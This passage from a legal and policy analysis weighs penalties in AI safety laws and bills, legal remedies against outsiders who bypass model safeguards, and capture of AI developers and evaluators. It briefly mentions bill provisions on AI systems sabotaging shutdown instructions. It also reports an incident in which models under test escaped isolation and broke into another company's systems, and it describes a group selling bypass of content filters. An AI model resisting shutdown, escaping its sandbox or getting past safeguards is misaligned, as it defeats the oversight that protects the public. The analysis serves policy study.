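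Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, becoming the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its penalty caps match New York's, and the audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The version of *SB0315* that the state Senate passed makes failing to have an audit a fifth punishable breach (Illinois General Assembly). Audits may deter breaches more than the fines do, because they raise the chance that somebody notices a breach. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so they presumably found its terms acceptable.

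The New York and Illinois duties apply in addition to those in other laws, so all three states could punish a developer for the same broken promise. For a first violation, the three penalties would total at most $3 million.

### Bills in Congress

Most of the federal proposals would set fines by the day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to cut off users and shut their systems down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation. The size of the fine would depend partly on how much the company was to blame, but the government would not have to prove intent. A company that corrected a minor or technical fault within 30 days of discovering it would not be fined.

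The same bill would let the Secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a system after certain incidents, such as the system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down or its unintended behaviour killing at least ten people. Defying the order would cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have to confirm that it had obeyed, and the government would then check by audit, inspection or other means.

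*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would impose duties similar to those in the state laws, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and each day counted as a separate violation. To penalize a false statement in a report about a model, the government would have to show that the developer knew it was false. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Violating a suspension order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

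The FRONTIER Act would also narrow California's gap for start-ups. The Act would treat a developer as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years. Spending probably indicates how capable a company's models are better than revenue does.

A separate proposal by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner sets a penalty of $250,000 per violation per day. Some other bills set a minimum fine instead of a cap. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would charge at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without meeting the requirements of a federal evaluation programme. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a bill that would charge at least $100,000 a day for denying the National Security Agency access to a model. A minimum prevents a regulator or court from imposing a token fine but allows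 a much larger one.

Senate negotiators have also been drafting a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that the bill would let the government block a model's release and let the company challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not yet published any text, and Stan mentions no penalty.

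The two House bills date from July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act going to committee that day. Both bills were still under consideration in mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. WLRN thought substantive action unlikely before the November elections. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

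### What it would take to outweigh a $200 million gain

The table applies these caps to the developer from the previous section, which can gain $200 million by skipping a safety control. To deter the developer, penalties must total $200 million if punishment is certain, or $2 billion if the chance of punishment is 1 in 10. The last column shows what each clause would need to reach those sums, with the figure for $2 billion in brackets. It assumes the maximum penalty every time and treats euros as dollars.

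| Clause | Status | Conduct punished | State of mind | Maximum | Enforcer | Needed to reach $200 million ($2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Fines possible since August 2026 | Breaches by developers of general-purpose models | Intent or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Turnover of $6.7 billion ($67 billion) |
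| EU AI Act, Article 99, highest tier | Fines possible since August 2025 | Banned AI practices | Affects the amount | 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | National authorities | Turnover of $2.9 billion ($29 billion) |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | None, with a good-faith exception for statements | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | 200 violations (2,000) |
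| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | State Attorney General | 68 violations (668) |
| Illinois law | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | As in California, plus missing audits | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | State Attorney General | 68 violations (668) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed July 2026 | No shutdown capability, unreported incidents | Affects the amount | $2 million a day | Secretary of Homeland Security | 100 days (1,000) |
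| AI Kill Switch Act, orders | Proposed July 2026 | Defying an emergency order | Affects the amount | $20 million a day | Secretary of Homeland Security | 10 days (100) |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed July 2026 | Breaking duties on frameworks, audits and reports | Knowledge, for false reports | $1 million per violation per day | US and participating state Attorneys General | One violation for 200 days (2,000) |
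| FRONTIER Act, orders | Proposed July 2026 | Defying an emergency order | Wilfulness, for criminal liability | $10 million per violation per day | Federal government | One violation for 20 days (200) |

The Schatz-Warner figure of $250,000 would take 800 days for one violation, or 8,000 days at a 1-in-10 chance.

The total penalty under SB 53 depends on how courts count violations, because the penalty clause does not define a violation or add a charge for each day. A creative prosecutor might find ten in the release of one untested model by counting every skipped test and every misleading sentence in the accompanying report. The penalty would then be $10 million, or 5 percent of the $200 million gain.

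The EU's fine is far more serious, but its cap depends on the company's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the cap is $600 million, so the fine deters the breach only if the chance of paying it is at least one in three. At a chance of one in ten, the expected penalty is $60 million. A start-up with $100 million in revenue faces a cap of €15 million, although it might gain as much from the breach as a larger rival.

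Daily penalties grow with the length of the breach. Suppose the developer gains its $200 million by releasing a model two months early, and runs the missing test after 60 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 60 days would cost up to $60 million. Four such violations would cost up to $240 million, which is enough to outweigh the gain if punishment is certain. The daily charge also gives a developer that has already broken the rule a reason to run the test sooner, which California's flat penalty does not. It works less well for a breach that ends within a day, such as a false statement that the company corrects the next morning.

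The penalties for defying an emergency order are stronger than a comparison with the EU's percentage-based fines suggests, because the chance of punishment is much higher. The government has issued the order and will be watching whether the company obeys. If a company kept a banned model running, penalties under the Kill Switch Act would therefore wipe out a $200 million gain in about ten days. But the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would require an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither power would do much about a developer that skipped a test without being caught.

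Even these penalties are too small to deter a developer in a race. If defying an order were worth $100 billion, the value of the shortcut in the earlier race example, a fine of $20 million a day would take 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, to equal that gain. The government would have to rely on criminal charges or a court order, and on being able to enforce them.

### Developers that write their own rules

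Of the breaches covered by the state laws, a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework comes closest to bypass as defined here. Punishing that failure spares legislators from having to decide which tests a new technology needs, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

A developer that makes specific safety promises runs a greater risk of penalties in California than one that takes the same precautions but makes vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to run 20 named tests before every release, another promises to run "appropriate evaluations", and each runs 15 tests. The first has broken its framework in up to five ways and could owe the state $5 million, while a prosecutor would struggle to show that the second had broken anything.

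The laws require a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which sounds like a slightly higher standard. A framework that leaves out a subject altogether does not comply. But these requirements don't set a minimum number of tests or a maximum level of risk, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes and justifies the change.

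For now, developers probably gain little by making vague promises, because the fines for breaking specific ones are small. Customers, employees and investors may value clear promises, and losing their trust could cost a developer far more than $1 million. The incentive to be vague would grow if a state raised its cap to billions of dollars without also raising the minimum a framework must contain, because lawyers would then have a strong reason to remove specific commitments. Higher penalties for broken promises therefore need to come with rules about what developers must promise.

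The EU avoids much of this problem because the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks contain. The FRONTIER Act would add federal minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also make the biggest developers hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would catch weak commitments that a developer keeps, which a compliance audit would miss. But the developer would still choose and pay its assessor, which may be lenient to keep the client. The bill would require annual reports to Congress on whether these organisations are independent of the industry.

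### Federal preemption

The FRONTIER Act would use preemption, Congress's power to override state law, to stop states from imposing their own duties on developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause is meant to override. Laws that apply to everyone would remain in force, so victims could presumably still bring ordinary negligence suits against developers.

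Preemption would not necessarily weaken the penalties. Breaking a framework for 60 days might count as one violation in California and cost $1 million, while the federal maximum would be $60 million. However, developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, and if preemption took effect immediately, nobody could penalise them for breaking their frameworks in the meantime.

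Who enforces the law may matter more. State Attorneys General could opt in and sue for the federal penalties, which would keep some of the advantage of having several enforcers. If three states each had an independent 10 percent chance of punishing a breach, the chance that at least one would succeed is 27 percent. But once the US Attorney General sued a developer, states could not start new cases over the same violations and would have to pause existing ones, which could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer might therefore sue it and then settle for very little.

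The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. That could strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on penalties that the negotiators had not made public. The Kill Switch Act has no such override, so its fines would add to any state fines.

New York has already prepared for a federal law in a less drastic way. Its regulator may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting, which spares developers from following two sets of reporting rules. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal standard also violates the New York law, so the state can still penalize it.

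### Objections to the penalties

One objection to these laws is that people may mistake the legal minimum for adequate safety. Governor Gavin Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Company managers might likewise stop at whatever the framework requires. California's legislators partly accepted the point in SB 53, which states that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed. The New York and Illinois laws also leave other legal duties in place, so meeting the minimum does not automatically protect a developer from a negligence suit, though it might help persuade a jury that the developer had been careful.

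A more familiar complaint is that the rules will hold back innovation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that when Congress was considering an earlier draft in June 2026, industry critics warned that its audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. President Trump argued in September that strong regulation could drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The fines alone could hardly do that, because $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's penalty clause covers, and the EU's cap scales with company size.

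The cost of audits and delayed releases is a better argument. The bills limit that cost by reserving the heaviest duties for the biggest developers. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require licensed assessors only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. The bills also protect secrets by letting developers redact published reports and restrict what auditors can copy, but outsiders are less likely to spot a breach in a heavily redacted report.

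The hardest objection is that an official could use a shutdown power to punish a company for its politics or extract an unrelated favour. The Kill Switch Act defines an incident to include any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which, read broadly, could cover many ordinary malfunctions. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred, issue the shutdown order, rule on the company's request for reconsideration and set the fine. If the Secretary did not answer the request within five days, it would count as refused. A company that was sure the order was unlawful and kept its system running while it waited could run up $100 million in fines in those five days.

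Representative Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, argued for giving the government clear authority and a process to shut down "rogue" models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). The bill would require any order to be proportionate, and the Secretary would have to consult two other agencies and report to Congress. The company could appeal to a federal court.

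The FRONTIER Act has stricter limits. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. At a hearing, the government would have to justify the order. The bill would also bar federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. But courts could hear only constitutional challenges while a provisional order was in force, so a company might lose more than a month of business to a bad order before a judge could consider the evidence. Earlier review would reduce that risk, but it would also give a company with a dangerous model more time to keep it running.

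## Penalties for outsiders who break a model's safeguards

The frontier AI laws and bills penalize developers, so penalizing an outside user for bypassing a model's safeguards means relying on older laws about hacking, copyright and contracts. Ordinary criminal law applies if the user goes on to commit fraud or make a weapon, whether or not the model had a safeguard against it, but bypassing a safeguard is much harder to punish on its own.

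### Computer misuse law

The main American anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). According to *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a typical claim requires proof that the defendant accessed a protected computer without authorization, or beyond the authorization granted, and obtained information from it. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. The maximum prison term ranges from 1 to 20 years, depending on the offence.

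An ordinary prompt usually does not count as unauthorized access, because a customer has permission to send text to the model and read the reply. The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), about a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that people with access to a system do not violate the CFAA merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says the decision left some of the law unsettled. *Ignore Prior Instructions* finds that some attacks on AI agents can likewise succeed without anyone technically exceeding their access.

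The CFAA also bans damaging a computer, and this clause covers authorized users too. According to *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), a prosecutor must show that the defendant knowingly sent a program, code or command and thereby intentionally caused damage. Damage includes any impairment to the "integrity" of a program or system. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points to this clause because many attacks on AI may not require unauthorized access. A prosecutor could argue that a prompt that defeats a filter impairs the program's integrity. But the prompt normally leaves the model unchanged for other users, and a user who wanted an answer did not necessarily intend damage.

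Companies can also sue under the CFAA, but they usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and a single forbidden answer rarely costs that much. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks developers could also be liable under the CFAA for recklessness if they deliberately disabled a model's guardrails while leaving it connected to outside networks.

### The ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans getting around technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans making or selling tools designed mainly for that purpose. The claimant has to show that the technology effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and that the defendant got around it or supplied a tool for doing so.

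When a user bypasses safeguards with an ordinary prompt, it is hard to identify a copyrighted work that the safeguards protect. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that AI output currently gets no copyright protection and that the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, may not get any either. A developer could reply that its model has memorized copyrighted books and that the safeguards stop users from extracting them. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work, partly because the safeguards may be too brittle to count as technical protection under the law, so the safeguards that most need legal support may be the least likely to get it.

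### Breach of contract

Contract law fits an ordinary prompt better, since AI companies' terms of use typically forbid harmful uses. A company suing a user must prove that the user agreed to the terms and broke them. To recover more than a token sum, it must also prove a loss. This is the weakest part of the claim, because contract damages compensate and generally do not punish, and a forbidden answer may have cost the company only a few cents of computing.

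Some courts might not enforce the terms, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that would create a private substitute for copyright. A federal appeals court used this reasoning to reject a claim by Genius, a lyrics website that had tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying lyrics Genius did not own. Other appeals courts almost always let such contract claims proceed. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful use to fare better than bans on training a competing model. If OpenAI sued a group for using ChatGPT in a disinformation campaign, for example, it could argue that it objected to the deception and not to the copying of text.

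Even an enforceable contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it does not reach someone who gets the output or a modified model from another user. AI companies also have a reason not to sue. Many trained their models on material collected from websites whose terms may have forbidden it, and winning against their own users could strengthen those websites' case against them. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI company that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. The usual penalty was a suspended account.

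### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

That December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using stolen customer credentials and custom software to break into its Azure OpenAI service, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The alleged conduct went well beyond writing an ordinary prompt. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, allegedly sold access to others and gave them instructions for producing forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

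In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims under the CFAA, both of Section 1201's bans, trademark law, the federal racketeering law, and state laws against interfering with Microsoft's computers and with its customer contracts. None is for breach of the terms of use. Microsoft sought damages and disgorgement. Under Section 1201, it also claimed $200 to $2,500 per violation as an alternative to proving its losses. For at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million, with the same range again for supplying the tools.

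The stolen credentials make this a much easier case than one against a paying customer. Whoever used them had no authorization, which solves the main problem under the CFAA. The stolen credentials also gave Microsoft a conventional Section 1201 argument, that the defendants had bypassed the authentication system protecting its copyrighted software. Microsoft went further and argued that bypassing its content filters was also circumvention, because it opened otherwise closed parts of the software. If courts accepted that theory, it could apply to some people who use their own accounts.

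The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Neither order is a final ruling on the legal claims. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) also reports that the company was preparing criminal referrals. It had identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, records the seizure of the group's domains but mentions no arrest, conviction or damages award. For other groups, it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt.

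Microsoft described the effect on the group's members as "a powerful deterrent impact". Some of them started blaming one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, which suggests that they feared being identified. Others published the lawyers' personal information. But Microsoft said in its complaint that the defendants would have kept using the stolen credentials after September 2024 if it had not cancelled them, and that they would probably resume if they got new ones. The cancellation, three months before the lawsuit, prevented further use of those credentials rather than deterring it.

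### Removing provenance marks

A provenance mark is a label or hidden data showing that content came from an AI system. Some laws directly punish tampering with these marks, so the state does not have to prove that anyone broke into a computer.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden marks in the content their systems produce. Their contracts must require licensees to keep this marking function. Henderson and Lemley explain that if a licensee disables it, the provider has 96 hours after finding out to revoke the licence, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The penalties fall mainly on the provider, which can owe $5,000 for each day of a violation. A licensee that keeps using the system faces an injunction and legal costs but no fine under the act, and the act sets no penalty for a user who strips the mark from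 a single image. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start to August 2026. Starting in January 2027, the amendment also bars large online platforms from knowingly removing provenance data from content that people post.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, target the person who tampers more directly. They forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or to supply tools for doing so. The COPIED Act, reintroduced in the US Senate in 2025, would ban knowingly removing or disabling provenance information as part of an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. American copyright law already bans removing information that identifies a work's owner, but only if the person knew or should have known that this would help someone infringe copyright. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

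The requirement of malice or deception protects people who remove a mark by accident, for example by cropping or compressing a picture, but it also makes a case harder to prove. Detection is a bigger problem, because successful removal destroys the easiest evidence that the content came from an AI system. Microsoft's trademark claim against Storm-2139 shows how poorly older law fits such removal. Microsoft alleges that the group's software could replace the provenance data in its images, but the trademark claim concerns images that still carried Microsoft's name.

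### Researchers who test safeguards

The main objection to penalties for bypassing safeguards is that they also frighten people who do it to report weaknesses. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, cover the CFAA, Section 1201 and contract law, all of which a company would also use against a malicious user. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) reports that people studying generative AI have begun to receive the kind of legal threats that security researchers have long faced.

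Researchers may well be easier to deter than criminals. They publish under their own names and have employers and savings to lose, so they are more likely to be sued than an anonymous user in another country, and a lawsuit would hurt them more. Deterring them also helps careless developers, because outside testing is one of the few ways to find out that a safety control does not work. In terms of the earlier model, a penalty that deters researchers lowers the probability that a developer will be caught.

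*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A companion promise would protect researchers from losing their accounts, which is a more common danger than a lawsuit. A company can give much of this protection on its own, because authorization is central to the CFAA and the company grants it. But a company's promise covers only civil claims. Generating some kinds of images is a crime in certain places even when the purpose is to test a filter, so the paper also calls for clear government guidelines and, where appropriate, a government safe harbour. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but a later administration can withdraw that policy, and testing a chatbot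 for racial bias, for example, may not count as security research.

Researchers and the Justice Department also asked the US Copyright Office for relief from Section 1201. Every three years, the Office considers which activities to exempt from its ban on circumventing access controls. In October 2024 the Office recommended against an exemption for research on generative AI, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office reasoned that researchers' difficulties came largely from companies' power to suspend their accounts, which an exemption would not change. This reasoning suggests that Section 1201 was not the researchers' biggest obstacle.

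Europe has since gone further. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. In the United States, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) was still recommending that lawmakers and developers create safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, but only if it follows established best practices. That condition answers the worry that criminals would call themselves researchers, but a developer that set the best practices could write them to exclude its critics.

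### Whether the threat deters outsiders

For most outside users, the expected penalty is close to zero. If getting past a safeguard is worth $20 to a user and the company sues one such user in 100,000, the penalty would have to be $2 million to deter that user. Section 1201's highest statutory sum is $2,500 for an act of circumvention, which makes the expected penalty 2.5 cents, even if the section applies. Trying costs almost nothing, many people can do it at once, and false names or borrowed accounts make them expensive to trace. Suspending an account is a small penalty, but it is probably a better deterrent than a lawsuit because the company can do it quickly without going to court.

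Legal penalties are more likely to work against people who sell bypass as a service. There are fewer of them, they have to advertise, and they depend on websites that a court can seize. If a group expects to earn $100,000 and has a 1-in-5 chance of being sued successfully, a $500,000 judgment would be enough to deter it. That is the bottom of the range that Microsoft claimed for circumvention, so the damages available are about the right size, but they would be hard to collect from individuals scattered across several countries.

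These measures do not work well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Users need no account that a company could suspend, and the CFAA hardly applies because they do not enter anyone else's system. Henderson and Lemley note that there was no reliable way to stop people from modifying such models for harmful purposes, and that the licences may be unenforceable if copyright does not protect the weights. California's 96-hour rule has the same weakness, because revoking a licence does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

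Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban specific harmful uses than leave companies to enforce their own terms of use. The San Francisco City Attorney took a similar approach in August 2024, suing the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The case did not depend on whether anyone had broken a safeguard or violated a licence. A law against harmful use can therefore apply to users of open models, but only after someone notices the harm, and it adds little deterrence for the most dangerous users. Someone planning a mass killing already faces life in prison or execution, so an extra penalty for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards is unlikely to stop them.

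## Legal protection against capture by owners, industry and governments

People with power over a developer, an evaluator or a regulator can change how a safety control works for everyone, often without breaking a law, whereas an outsider who gets past a model's safeguards usually leaves them in place for everyone else. Protections against capture come mostly from charity law, contract law and the US Constitution, and few involve a fine.

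### Owners: the OpenAI agreements

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a commercial subsidiary. In 2024 it proposed to free the business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI changed the plan, and in October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments from the company. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint its directors.

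The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over its safety decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

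The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a serious weakening of its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but no period is set. These notices give the state time to go to court but no power to veto the changes.

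OpenAI's promise to stay in California is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. Directors who decided that leaving would serve the mission could therefore probably move OpenAI out of the state after giving notice. Moving the headquarters would not end California's oversight, though, because the state also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there.

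Delaware's statement of no objection contains most of the same commitments, but not the promise about California. Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as all of humanity.

The California agreement contains no fine or other stated penalty for a breach. OpenAI must pay the state only the reasonable cost of reviewing the transactions that require notice. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the Attorney General reserves all his rights, so he could ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep a promise. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argues that the attorneys general could also step in if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because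 the nonprofit's directors would then be violating their duties to the mission.

A court order is a poor deterrent to a first breach. If the company gained $200 million by releasing a model without the committee's approval, an order issued afterward could prevent a repetition but would not by itself take back the money. A challenge to the restructuring itself is a larger threat. California's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed all the material facts, so a serious concealment might allow the Attorney General to bring such a challenge. That could cost OpenAI far more than any fine, but a judge would probably hesitate to take apart a company of that size.

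The agreements also leave owners some influence over the people meant to restrain them. When the restructuring took effect, the two boards had the same members except for Kolter. Shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit received a 26 percent stake and will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A committee that delays a profitable model may therefore reduce its own nonprofit's wealth.

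In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reviewed the company's record on 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with another eight, mostly for lack of public information. It considered three potentially breached: the mission-only duty, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most company directors be independent. It rated one commitment partly met and another uncertain. The remaining two were not yet due. For one of them, OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board.

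The campaign's main evidence on the mission-only duty is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but decided they did not need to stop it. That may have been a bad decision, but it does not show that directors put profit before the mission. The duty concerns the reasons for a decision, so a court would need evidence of those reasons, such as minutes or emails, to find a breach.

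OpenAI says its controls are working and that it is strengthening them. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no pushback. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In August it announced new safeguards, slower training and an update to its safety framework. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

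OpenAI has also split its safety promises between two documents. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. According to the campaign, the new document omits the older one's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of risk, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older one commits it to working with outside evaluators. OpenAI can be fined under SB 53 for breaking the newer, weaker document. Fining developers for breaking their own rules gives them an incentive to promise less, although a $1 million fine is so small that OpenAI may have had other reasons for weakening its promises.

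### Industry: regulators and evaluators

Industries can capture regulators partly because the people who gain from a weak rule care about it much more than the people who lose. Suppose a safety rule would cost one developer $200 million and benefit 300 million people by $1 each. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but the developer would spend up to $200 million to stop the rule, while no citizen would spend more than a dollar to defend it. Officials therefore hear mostly from the developer. They also depend on it for technical information and may hope to work for it later.

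American law forbids the crudest ways of capturing regulators. Bribing a federal official carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to three times the bribe. Former officials may not represent a company before the government on specific matters they handled, and wilfully breaking that rule carries up to five years in prison. Only public prosecutors can bring these cases. Companies may legally lobby, pay for friendly research and hire former officials to advise them behind the scenes.

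Courts offer limited help when a captured regulator does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Someone harmed by a lax regulator usually has to persuade legislators, whom the industry also lobbies, to change the law.

Outside evaluators are easier to capture in some respects because they depend on the developer's cooperation. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may lose access to the next model, and may also lose income if the developer pays it. This can influence a report even if the developer makes no threats. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors reported factories' pollution more truthfully under a system in which the factories no longer chose and paid them. Boeing employees carried out some of the safety certification of Boeing's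 own aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

Two developers have published terms that give evaluators some protection. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

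Without a veto, a developer cannot legally block a whole report, but it can still use the other terms of the agreement to influence what the public learns. A redaction might remove the detail that makes a finding alarming, and a three-month delay might hold back a warning until after the model's release. The agreed scope matters even more, because an evaluator cannot report on what it was never allowed to examine.

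Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But American bank examiners work for the government under a statute, so a bank cannot end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings. An examiner who accepts a loan or gift from a bank he examines can also go to prison for up to a year. An AI evaluator with a private contract doesn't have the examiner's right to enter or face that particular penalty.

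### Why private contracts cannot carry huge penalties

To deter capture, an evaluator could in principle demand a contract that requires the developer to pay it $2 billion for ever suppressing a report or releasing a model without a promised test, but a court would probably refuse to enforce that clause. The penalty would have to be that large to deter a breach worth $200 million to the developer if the chance of punishment were 1 in 10.

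Judges in the English and American traditions generally leave punishment to the state. Under the usual American rule, damages fixed in advance in a contract must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. An evaluator that loses a $1 million assignment would have trouble justifying damages of $2 billion, even if the public had been exposed to a much larger risk.

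English law is more flexible. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court decided *Cavendish v. Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v. Beavis* together, ruling that a sum payable on breach is an unlawful penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. *ParkingEye* concerned an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator did not have to prove an £85 loss, because it had a legitimate interest in running a parking scheme that worked.

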